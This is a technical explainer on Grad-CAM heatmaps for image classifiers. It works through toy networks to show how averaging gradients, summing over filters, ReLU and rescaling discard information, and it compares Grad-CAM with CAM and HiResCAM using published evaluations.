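# Grad-CAM heatmaps and per-filter importance: what averaging gradients can hide

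## What are filters, feature maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network that works on images. The network is usually a classifier, which takes in a photograph and returns a score for each class in its list, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". For one photograph and one class, Grad-CAM produces a heatmap, a coarse grid of numbers that software colours and lays over the photograph. Warm colours are meant to mark the places that raised the score for that class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image recognition.

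The heatmap calculation uses hundreds or thousands of filters, which are the network's separate pattern detectors. What happens to them during the calculation is easier to see in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### From pixels to a class score

A filter is a small grid of learned numbers. The network slides it over the image, multiplies the filter's numbers at each position by the pixel values underneath, and adds up the products. Lecture slides in the MIT Open Learning Library show this on an image that is a single row of ten pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright:

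0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0

The filter in the slides is −1 1 −1. It fits at eight positions and gives the sums −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. The only positive sum is at the sixth position, where a bright pixel sits between two dark ones, so this filter detects isolated dots.

Next comes ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The result, 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0, is the filter's feature map: the grid of its activations over the positions of one image. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, give the rule as a formula. With $f_k$ for the numbers in filter $k$ and $x_{ij}$ for the patch of input at position $(i,j)$, it reads

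$$A_k(i,j) = \max(f_k \cdot x_{ij},\, 0)$$

Real images have two dimensions and three colour values per pixel, and real networks stack many such layers. Filters in a later layer slide over the feature maps of the previous layer, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns and cover larger regions of the original image. Papers also call a filter a channel, a unit or a neuron.

Suppose the toy network has a second filter, 1 1 1, and subtracts 2 from each of that filter's sums before the ReLU. This filter responds only to three bright pixels in a row, so the network now has a bar detector as well as a dot detector. The new filter's feature map is 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0.

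To classify the image, the network must turn these two maps into one number per class. A simple way is to use global average pooling, a layer that replaces each feature map with its mean. Here both means are 1/8. Lin and colleagues proposed this layer as a substitute for fully connected layers, which give every activation its own weight for every output and easily overfit the training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network had a test error of 10.41% with global average pooling and 11.59% with a fully connected layer instead. They also wrote that pooling "sums out the spatial information". For example, the mean of the dot map would be 1/8 wherever the dot lay in the row.

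A linear classifier then multiplies each mean by a weight for the class and adds the products. The toy class "dot" has weight 8 for the dot filter and −4 for the bar filter, so its class score, written $y$, is 8 × 1/8 − 4 × 1/8 = 0.5. Most classifiers finish with a softmax, which turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one. Grad-CAM uses the score before the softmax.

### Class activation mapping

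The score of 0.5 carries no location. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that in a network of this shape one can get the location back by rearranging the sum. Write $w_k$ for the weight between filter $k$ and the class, and $Z$ for the number of positions in a feature map. The network computes

$$y = \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) \right)$$

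It averages over positions first and adds over filters second. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on that order, so the same score is also

$$y = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j) \right)$$

The bracket in the second line has one value for every position. That grid of values is the class activation map, and the method is class activation mapping (CAM). In the toy network the map is −4 at the third position, where the bar is, 8 at the sixth, where the dot is, and zero everywhere else. Its mean is 4/8, which is the class score again. (Zhou and colleagues leave out the division by $Z$ and set the classifier's constant term to zero. The first choice affects only the scale, and they found that the second made little or no difference to classification.)

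So CAM splits the score exactly over positions. To display the map, we enlarge it to the size of the image. For a given image, the maps for different classes differ only because the weights differ, since every class uses the same feature maps. For one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues show a map for "dome" that highlights the round upper part and a map for "palace" that highlights the flat lower part.

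The derivation works only when global average pooling is followed directly by a linear classifier. In a network with fully connected layers near the end, no single weight $w_k$ links a feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the last layers of three classifiers, AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, with a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a softmax layer. They then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

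They report a loss of 1–2% in classification performance in most cases. That fits their top-5 errors, which count an image as wrong only if the true class is missing from the five highest scores. Top-1 errors, where only the highest score counts, rose more. GoogLeNet's went from 31.9% to 35.0%, and AlexNet's went from 42.6% to 51.1% before two extra convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. The procedure also meant that anyone who wanted an explanation of the original AlexNet got one for the modified network instead.

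### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to produce such maps without changing a network's architecture or retraining it. They also wanted them for networks that do more than classify, such as models that write captions or answer questions about a picture. Those networks lack the weight $w_k$, so Grad-CAM uses a gradient in its place.

The gradient of the class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score would change if that activation changed slightly. Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network as a single differentiable function from pixels to class scores, which is why this gradient exists. One backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes the gradients for all the activations of a layer.

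The method then goes as follows.

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last one, run the image through the network and keep that layer's feature maps $A_k$.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in the layer, $\partial y / \partial A_k(i,j)$. This gives one number per filter and position.
3. Average each filter's gradients over all positions. The mean is the filter's Grad-CAM weight:

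$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the weighted maps of all filters together, and apply ReLU to the sum:

$$L(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i,j) \right)$$

5. Divide the result by its largest value, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and enlarge it to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to things like object parts and its feature maps still preserve position, which fully connected layers lose. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heatmaps got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers. However, the last layer's feature maps have low resolution. In VGG-16, the network Selvaraju and colleagues used most, they are 14 × 14 grids.

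The Grad-CAM paper tested some of the other choices by drawing boxes around objects and counting the misses. Removing ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%, which the paper explains by saying that places with negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. Taking the largest gradient of each filter instead of the mean gave an error of 59.96%, so on this measure averaging hardly differed from its nearest alternative.

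The toy network shows how Grad-CAM relates to CAM. Raising any activation in the dot map by 1 raises that map's mean by 1/8, so the score rises by 8/8 = 1. The gradient is therefore 1 at all eight positions of the dot map and, by the same reasoning, −0.5 at all eight positions of the bar map. Since the gradient is constant within each map, averaging it over the positions leaves both values unchanged.

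| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot map, weight 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar map, weight −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum is the class activation map divided by 8. Wherever CAM applies, $\alpha_k = w_k / Z$, and the constant factor drops out when the heatmap is rescaled. Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM a generalisation of CAM in this sense. Their proof covers only networks like the toy one, where the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map. With more layers between the feature maps and the score, the gradients within one map can differ from place to place, even in sign, and averaging them loses that variation.

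*Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a code example for the Keras programming library, follows the recipe closely. It removes the softmax from a classifier named Xception and takes the gradients at the last convolutional layer. It averages them into a list, `pooled_grads`, with one entry per filter. It then multiplies the feature maps by that list, sums over filters, sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it makes one heatmap for "chow" and one for "Egyptian cat". The feature maps are identical in both runs, so the difference between the heatmaps comes entirely from `pooled_grads`. However, the function discards this list and returns only the heatmap.

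### The localisation result

By 2017 the main quantitative evidence for Grad-CAM came from the ImageNet localisation challenge, which asks for an object's class and a box around it. An answer counts only if both are right. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. None of the networks they compared had been trained on boxes.

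| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM on the rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of CAM on the first measure and slightly behind on the second. Because a wrong class counts as a miss, part of its top-1 lead may come from a better underlying classifier rather than better maps. The result does suggest that Grad-CAM can produce maps of about CAM's quality without rebuilding the network. Both the numbers and the networks are now dated, and newer methods also find objects from class labels alone. *A Realistic Protocol* (Murtaza, 2025) evaluates eight methods from 2016 to 2023, including the original CAM.

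### Where the evidence lies, and which filters carry it

Grad-CAM provides information about filters as well as locations. Step 3 produces one number, or weight, for every filter, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe as the importance of the feature map for the class. They also used the highest and lowest weights to write explanations in words. But the weights are an intermediate result, and the channel sum in step 4 merges them into the heatmap.

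One of the networks that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt has 1,024 filters and feature maps of 14 × 14. Grad-CAM computes 1,024 weights for it, one per filter, and then a heatmap of 196 values, one per position. Nobody can recover the 1,024 weights from the 196 values. In the toy example, the final heatmap would be exactly the same without the bar filter, although that filter lowered the score by half a point.

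Selvaraju and colleagues gave a question-answering model a photograph of a fire hydrant and asked what colour it was. For the answer "red", the Grad-CAM heatmap covered the red lower part of the hydrant, and for the answer "yellow" it covered the yellow cap. The heatmap for "red" could come from a filter that responds to red, but it could also come from filters that respond to the shape of the hydrant's body, or to paint on metal, and happen to be active in the same place.

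A heatmap estimates, well or badly, where in the image the evidence for a class lies. Finding which filters carry that evidence requires a score for each filter, computed before summing over channels.

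## What does each step of Grad-CAM discard?

Grad-CAM discards information at four steps. Averaging the gradients removes the differences between positions within one filter, and the channel sum removes the differences between filters. ReLU then removes negative totals, and rescaling removes the overall size of the remaining values. The method has hardly changed since 2016, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the average, the weighted sum and the ReLU as the way to compute a heatmap.

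A made-up network with five filters and four positions is small enough to follow these losses by hand.

### Five filters, four positions

The head of a network is everything between the chosen feature maps and the class score. In this example the head is linear and has no constant term, so the score is a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights. Each position has its own weight, as in a fully connected layer. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is that activation's weight.

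| Filter | Activations | Gradients | Contribution | Grad-CAM weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0, 4, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 | −1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 5 |

A filter's contribution here is the sum of its four products of gradient and activation. The contributions add up to the class score of 16.

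The last two columns rank the filters very differently. Filter 1 supplies three quarters of the score but has a weight of zero. Filter 5 has the largest weight but contributes nothing to the score, because it is inactive on this image. Its weight does not affect the heatmap, since it multiplies a row of zeros, but it would mislead anyone who read the weights as a list of the filters the network had used.

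The next table shows the gradient multiplied by the activation at each position, which splits the 16 points across both filters and positions. The last row is the Grad-CAM map before ReLU and rescaling.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
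| Filter 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over filters | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Position 1 accounts for 13 of the 16 points, yet the Grad-CAM map is flat. Filter 1 is missing only from the Grad-CAM map. Filters 3 and 4 are missing from both maps, for a different reason.

### Averaging over positions

Filter 1's 12 points come from position 1, where its gradient is 3. Its gradient at the other three positions is −1, so the same pattern at any of them would have lowered the score. A filter that detects blue might behave like this for the class "meadow", if blue at the top of a picture is probably sky and blue lower down is probably water.

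The gradients for filter 1 are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and their mean is zero. Grad-CAM therefore multiplies the filter's whole feature map by zero, so the filter contributes nothing to the heatmap even though it produces most of the score. This is cancellation across positions, in which large positive and negative gradients sum to zero.

If filter 1's activation of 4 moves from position 1 to position 2, its contribution changes from 12 to −4, and the class score falls from 16 to 0. The Grad-CAM map is still 1, 1, 1, 1 because filter 1's weight is still zero. So two inputs with very different class scores can have the same heatmap.

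Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, explain that once Grad-CAM has reduced a filter's gradients to one number, the filter's contribution to the heatmap must have the same relative magnitudes as its feature map, with the signs either all kept or all reversed. After a ReLU layer a feature map has no negative values, so wherever a filter is active, it can only add to the heatmap in all those places or subtract from it in all of them. Grad-CAM therefore cannot represent a filter that raises the score in one place and lowers it in another.

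Averaging can also give credit to regions that have no effect on the output. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) constructs an example for image search, where a network scores how similar two pictures are. The function in the example sets the left half of one picture's feature maps to zero before comparing, so nothing on the left can affect the output. The Grad-CAM heatmap still marks the left half. This violates the dummy axiom from cooperative game theory, under which a player who never changes the result gets no credit.

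Averaging a filter's gradients discards which positions affect the score. Suppose a single filter has activations 3, 3, 3, 3 at four positions and gradients 0, 0, 1, 1. Only positions 3 and 4 affect the score, and each contributes 3. The mean gradient is 0.5, so the Grad-CAM map is 1.5 at all four positions, and half the credit moves to positions 1 and 2.

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, point out that because Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions, the importance of each position depends on the gradients at the others. This is especially worrying when the object covers only a few positions. *On Thin Ice* (2025), which explains the output of animal detectors for aerial images, uses two heatmap methods that skip the averaging, because the animals in such images are often small or partly hidden.

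#### Variants under the same name

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, report that some implementations called "Grad-CAM" set negative gradients to zero before averaging, rather than taking the plain mean. In the five-filter network, this gives filter 1 a weight of 0.75 and filter 4 a weight of zero, and the map becomes 4, 5, 1, 1.

Filter 1 is visible again, so this variant prevents cancellation across positions. But the peak is now at position 2, where the products of gradient and activation add up to only 1. The variant discards filter 4's evidence against the class, which therefore no longer offsets filter 3's evidence for it.

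Selvaraju and colleagues also tried averaging the absolute values of the gradients, which prevents cancellation too. For the five filters this gives 7, 9, 1, 1, and filter 4 now counts in favour of the class. On ImageNet this version placed boxes slightly better than the standard one, with an error of 58.19% against 59.65%. They still preferred the plain mean, because using absolute values made the heatmaps look a bit worse. Most ImageNet pictures also contain only one class, so the test could not fully measure whether a heatmap separates one class from another.

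### The missing term is a covariance

The gap between filter 1's contribution of 12 and its Grad-CAM total of zero follows from a general identity. In this identity, $p$ is a position, $G_k(p)$ is the gradient of filter $k$ at $p$, and $\bar A_k$ is the filter's mean activation. As before, $\alpha_k$ is the mean gradient and $Z$ is the number of positions.

Split each gradient and each activation into its mean and a deviation from the mean:

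$$G_k(p) = \alpha_k + g_k(p), \qquad A_k(p) = \bar A_k + a_k(p)$$

Multiply the two and add over all positions. There are four terms, and two of them vanish, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. What remains is

$$\sum_p G_k(p)\,A_k(p) = Z\left(\alpha_k \bar A_k + \mathrm{Cov}_k\right), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p g_k(p)\,a_k(p)$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_k$ is the spatial covariance between gradient and activation. It is positive if the filter tends to be active where its gradient is above average, and negative if the filter tends to be active where its gradient is below average.

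Grad-CAM gives filter $k$ the value $\alpha_k A_k(p)$ at each position $p$, and these values sum to $Z\alpha_k \bar A_k$. So averaging the gradients keeps the product of the mean gradient and the mean activation, but drops the covariance between gradient and activation across positions.

For filter 1, the mean gradient is 0 and the mean activation is 1. The gradients and activations both deviate from their means by 3, −1, −1 and −1. The products of these deviations are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the covariance is their mean, 3, and the identity gives 4 × (0 × 1 + 3) = 12. The other four filters have constant gradients, so their covariance is zero. Over all filters, the Grad-CAM map adds up to 4 and the covariance terms to 12, which together make the score of 16.

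Another way to see the gap is to weight the gradients. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* replaces the plain mean with one in which each gradient counts in proportion to the activation at its position, as *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) proposes for its own filter weights. That weighted mean equals

$$\frac{\sum_p G_k(p)\,A_k(p)}{\sum_p A_k(p)} = \alpha_k + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_k}{\bar A_k}$$

For filter 1 it is 3 instead of 0, because the filter is active at position 1 only and the gradient there is 3.

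A covariance of zero guarantees the right total for a filter, but it does not guarantee the right map. The filter with activations 3, 3, 3, 3 and gradients 0, 0, 1, 1 has zero covariance, since its activations do not vary. Its Grad-CAM values add up to 6, which is correct, and half of them are in the wrong place. The error at a single position is

$$\sum_k \left(G_k(p) - \alpha_k\right) A_k(p)$$

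A filter adds to this error only at positions where it is active and its gradient differs from its mean, as filter 1 does at position 1 of the five-filter network. If every active filter has constant gradients, the error is zero everywhere. The error can also be zero at a position because the errors of different filters cancel there.

#### Heads that are not linear

The identity is algebra about two lists of numbers, so it holds for any head. For a linear head with no constant term, the left-hand sides, summed over filters, equal the class score. If the head consists of fully connected layers with ReLU between them, the score in a small neighbourhood of the given image is a linear function of the activations plus a constant, which comes from the head's bias terms. The sum of gradient times activation then equals the score minus that constant.

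Gradient times activation also has an interpretation that does not require the sum to match anything. Suppose the activations of all filters at each position are scaled by a shared multiplier, initially 1. The derivative of the score with respect to the multiplier at position $p$, evaluated when all multipliers are 1, is exactly $\sum_k G_k(p) A_k(p)$. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* uses this construction to derive Grad-CAM. The last step of the derivation replaces each $G_k(p)$ with its average over positions, which is valid only if the derivatives are the same at every position.

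### When averaging loses nothing

When global average pooling directly follows the feature maps, as in the toy network with the dot and bar filters, the rest of the network receives only the mean of each map. The derivatives are therefore the same at every position within a map, so their deviations from the average are zero and averaging discards nothing.

Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks with global average pooling followed by one fully connected layer. For these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and position-by-position multiplication (which they call HiResCAM) all give the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer. The network that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt for CAM also has this design, with 1,024 filters and 14 × 14 feature maps. One backward pass computes 200,704 gradients for those maps, but they have at most 1,024 distinct values, one per filter.

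Pooling is enough to make the gradients uniform, even if several fully connected layers follow it. The linear classifier makes the map add up to the class score, apart from the classifier's constant term. If the classifier after the pooling layer is nonlinear, Grad-CAM still agrees with position-by-position multiplication, but neither map necessarily divides the score exactly among positions.

The exception also depends on where one takes the gradients. They are uniform within each feature map that enters the pooling layer. In a standard ResNet, however, the output of the last convolution passes through an addition and a ReLU before pooling. Gradients taken at the convolution itself are zero wherever that ReLU outputs zero, so the gradients of one filter are no longer all equal.

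In earlier layers the gradients vary much more across positions, because more convolutions and ReLUs lie between a feature map and the pooling layer. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why Grad-CAM heatmaps at earlier layers are often meaningless. Suppose a filter in a middle layer responds to fur and is active on both the cat and the dog in a photograph. The gradients for "tiger cat" could differ between the two animals, but averaging gives the filter the same weight for both. If the other filters in the layer are no more selective, the heatmap cannot separate the cat from the dog. Averaging is only part of the problem, because Rebuffi and colleagues also found that features closer to the input are less sensitive to class.

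Without filter 1, the five-filter network is an example of the harmless case. Filters 2 to 5 all have constant gradients, so the network is then equivalent to global average pooling followed by a linear classifier with weights 4, 8, −4 and 20. The means of their feature maps are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, so the score is 4 + 4 − 4 + 0 = 4. The Grad-CAM map is 1, 1, 1, 1, and this time every value is correct.

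### Adding over filters

That correct map still gives position 2, where two filters are strongly active, the same value as positions 3 and 4, where only filter 2 is active. This is because filter 3 adds 4 points at position 2 and filter 4 takes 4 away. If the class is "dog", filter 3 responds to fur and filter 4 responds to a cat's whiskers, the heatmap gives the animal's face the same value as the wall behind it.

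This is cancellation across filters, and changing how the gradients are processed before the sum cannot prevent it as long as the sum keeps their signs. For example, position-by-position multiplication also gives position 2 a value of 1.

Deleting both filters 3 and 4 would change neither the heatmap nor the score for this image, but the network would behave differently on other images. In the full five-filter network, changing the picture so that only filter 4 switched off would raise the score from 16 to 20, and switching off only filter 3 would lower it to 12. The flat heatmap doesn't show that position 2 matters this much.

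At each position, the activations of all the filters form one vector, and the filter weights form another. The channel sum is their dot product, which equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Rebuffi and colleagues use this to relate Grad-CAM to their own method, NormGrad, which maps the product of the lengths without the cosine.

For filters 2 to 5, the weight vector is (1, 2, −1, 5) and the activation vector at position 2 is (1, 2, 4, 0). The product of their lengths is about 25.5, compared with about 5.6 at position 3, but the dot product is 1 at both positions. The vectors at position 2 are long but almost at right angles, so the activity there nearly vanishes from the heatmap. Using the product of lengths would make position 2 stand out, but it would not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

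That drawback is a good argument for keeping the sum. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi and colleagues describe the channel sum as a voting mechanism. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they compared the heatmap for the class that VGG-16 rated highest with the heatmap for the class it rated lowest. The two were negatively correlated with methods that sum over channels, including Grad-CAM, but almost identical with some other methods. Letting filters offset each other in the sum seems to be a large part of what makes a Grad-CAM heatmap specific to its class.

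A compromise is to remove each filter's negative products before combining the rest. *There and Back Again* includes a variant that does this and then takes the length of the remaining vector. In the example, position 2 would get √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, while positions 3 and 4 would get 1. This makes filter 3 visible, but not filter 4.

Even without cancellation, we can't tell from one number per position which filters produced it, as with the red part of the fire hydrant. In the position-by-position map, the value at position 1 would still be 13 if filters 1 and 2 swapped their contributions of 12 and 1. The same ambiguity exists in a standard ResNet, even though its heatmap divides the score exactly over positions.

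### Dropping negative totals

*Introduction to Computer Vision* describes the final ReLU as "retaining the positive contributions to the target class". This is true of the total at each position but not of individual filters, because ReLU comes after the channel sum. Filter 3's contribution of 4 is positive but is lost before ReLU applies. A filter with a negative contribution still lowers the result wherever other filters outweigh it.

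ReLU replaces every negative total with zero, which discards its size. If filter 4's activation at position 2 rises from 4 to 6, the total there becomes 1 + 4 − 6 = −1, the class score is 14, and the Grad-CAM map after ReLU is 1, 0, 1, 1. If the activation rises to 60 instead, the total becomes −55 and the class score −40, but the map does not change. A zero in the final map can mean that no filter was active at that position, that evidence for and against the class balanced exactly, or that the evidence against the class was overwhelming.

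ReLU helps in drawing boxes around objects, as the box test without it showed, but it removes the part of the heatmap that would help explain why a score is low. Selvaraju and colleagues offer what they call counterfactual explanations for that purpose. They reverse the sign of every gradient and change nothing else, so that the heatmap marks regions whose removal should raise the network's confidence in the class.

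With filter 4 at 6, the reversed calculation gives −1, 1, −1, −1 before ReLU and 0, 1, 0, 0 after it. Before rescaling, the ordinary and reversed maps together contain all the signed totals, so the loss at this step is easy to avoid by computing both maps or leaving out the ReLU.

The reversed map does not restore anything that an earlier step removed. When filter 4 has its original activation of 4, the map is zero everywhere, even though one filter lowers the score by 4 points.

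### Rescaling

Finally, software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, which discards how large the original values were. Lerma and Lucas give an extreme example in which they replace the class score with its exponential. This multiplies every gradient by that exponential, which is almost nine million for a score of 16, but the normalised heatmap stays the same.

Lerma and Lucas found that some implementations take gradients of the softmax probability instead of the class score. The probability of a class depends on the scores of all the classes, so its gradient mixes in the gradients of the other scores, and rescaling cannot remove them.

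The colour of a flat heatmap depends on how the map is normalised, a detail rarely given with published heatmaps. Dividing the map 1, 1, 1, 1 by its maximum leaves it unchanged, so software would colour the whole picture in the warmest shade. Min-max normalisation, which Lerma and Lucas assume, subtracts the smallest value and then divides by the range, which for this map means dividing zero by zero. If a programmer adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent an error, the result is zero everywhere, and the whole picture takes the coolest shade. The two methods agree whenever the smallest value is already zero, which is common after ReLU but not certain.

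More seriously, colours are not comparable between heatmaps. The maps 13, 1, 1, 1 and 0.13, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 look identical once rescaled. Even within one photograph, each class's heatmap is rescaled by its own maximum, so a deep red for "cat" and a deep red for "dog" can represent very different amounts of evidence.

Selvaraju and colleagues showed that a Grad-CAM heatmap can locate an object even when the network assigns its class a probability near zero. They added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two animals still highlighted them.

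Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness to adversarial noise, and for locating objects it is. It also means that a convincing heatmap for "boxer" is no sign that the network considers "boxer" likely. (The boxer's own score may have fallen much less than its probability, which also depends on how high the score for "airliner" rose.)

The size of a heatmap's values, which rescaling discards, can be useful, as another test in the Grad-CAM paper shows. The researchers made a heatmap for each of the five classes that a network rated highest for a picture. If the class was in the picture, the heatmap scored a hit when its highest point lay on an object of that class. If the class was absent, the method scored a hit by rejecting it, which it did when the heatmap's maximum fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, against 60.30% for c-MWP, an earlier method that passes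 a signal backwards through the network. The rejections work only with the values from before rescaling, because rescaling sets the maximum of every heatmap with any positive value to 1.

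## How much does the averaging matter in trained networks, and do other heatmap methods avoid it?

Averaging the gradients can erase from the heatmap the filter that supplies most of a class score, as it did with filter 1 of the five-filter network. That network was made up, so it shows only that this can happen. In many common classifiers, averaging loses nothing at the last convolutional layer, because global average pooling makes each filter's gradients the same at every position. To measure the effect, researchers have to use networks without global average pooling or look at earlier layers.

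### Skipping the average: HiResCAM

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed in 2020, is the position-by-position multiplication that gave 13, 1, 1, 1 for the five-filter network, where Grad-CAM gave 1, 1, 1, 1:

$$H(p) = \sum_k G_k(p)\,A_k(p)$$

The formula itself was not new. Earlier work used it under names such as "linear approximation" and "gradient times input". Draelos and Carin added a proof about when the map is exactly right. Suppose one fully connected layer follows the feature maps, as in the five-filter network, with weights $W_k(p)$ and now also a constant $b$:

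$$y = b + \sum_p \sum_k W_k(p)\,A_k(p)$$

Each gradient is a weight $W_k(p)$, so $H(p)$ is the inner sum for position $p$, and the map's values add up to $y - b$. A position has a positive value exactly when its terms together raise the score. Grad-CAM replaces each $W_k(p)$ with its mean over positions, which the network never uses to compute the score.

Draelos and Carin note that the guarantee fails if a second fully connected layer follows. They say they know of no class-specific, gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every architecture.

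To see how much the two maps differ in practice, they modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. They trained both on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects from 20 classes. Then they measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. Grad-CAM's mean distance per class ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class.

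HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition, because the "locations used" are the sums of weight times activation at each position, which is also how the HiResCAM map is computed. Grad-CAM's distances were above zero for every class in both networks, so averaging does change the map after real training. It is harder to say whether 3.03 is large, because an L2 distance grows with the number of positions and the size of the values, and it doesn't show whether a reader would draw a different conclusion from the picture.

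In the same paper's chest-scan examples, the two methods do lead to different conclusions. Draelos and Carin made both kinds of heatmap for two lung findings, using a network that predicts abnormalities from CT volumes. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might conclude that the network had learned to look for lung findings outside the lungs. These are chosen examples, though, and the paper does not count how often the two maps disagree in this way.

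#### Bigger maps and better outlines

Grad-CAM did better on another measure, intersection over union (IoU). Draelos and Carin turned each heatmap into an outline of the object, then divided the area shared by this outline and the true one by the total area the two covered. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%. On the DenseNet, the gap was much smaller, 29.4% against 28.9%.

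A study with crowd workers suggests why. For each of 250 pairs of image and class, five people compared the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps without knowing which was which. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% the HiResCAM one. For most classes, the workers also found Grad-CAM smoother and more focused on the object. But for potted plants, only 22% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 68% the HiResCAM one, so averaging doesn't always enlarge the highlight.

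A bigger highlight covers more of the object, which helps it match the object's outline even if the network used only a small part of the object. Draelos and Carin argue against ever using IoU to test explanations, since a network may recognise a boat by the water around it, and a correct heatmap would then mark the water. This seems right, but they also read HiResCAM's low IoU as a sign that their networks rely on background. That is less certain, because a network that recognises dogs by the head alone would also get a low IoU.

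For one photograph, they examined the filters behind the two maps. Of the 512 filters in the ResNet's last layer, they listed the 12 that contributed most to each heatmap, and 10 filters appeared on both lists. In that photograph, at least, averaging only slightly changed which filters were at the top and mostly affected how they contributed.

### Image regions that cannot affect the score

Another way to test heatmaps is to prevent part of the image from affecting the output. Any highlight in that part is then wrong, regardless of what counts as ground truth for the rest of the image.

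Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, used a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows. They fixed at zero all the weights that link the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer, and trained the rest on ImageNet. Each position in a feature map depends on a wide patch of the image, so pixels somewhat below the area covered by the top five rows can still influence the score. Only the lowest 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still classified reasonably well, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, against 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

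They then made 100 test images that each combined two photographs of the same kind of animal, one of them in the blocked strip. For each heatmap, they divided the L2 norm of the strip by the L2 norm of the whole map. A flat heatmap would score 49%, since √(54/224) is about 0.49. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on average, with wide variation between images, and HiResCAM scored 0%. A second set of 100 images, made with an image generator, gave nearly the same results.

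Averaging explains Grad-CAM's score. Every gradient in the nine blocked rows is zero. Including those zeros in the mean multiplies every filter's weight by 5/14, but rescaling the heatmap removes this factor. Grad-CAM therefore treats the blocked rows as if they were connected too. Filters that respond to the upper animal also respond to the lower one, so the heatmap highlights both animals.

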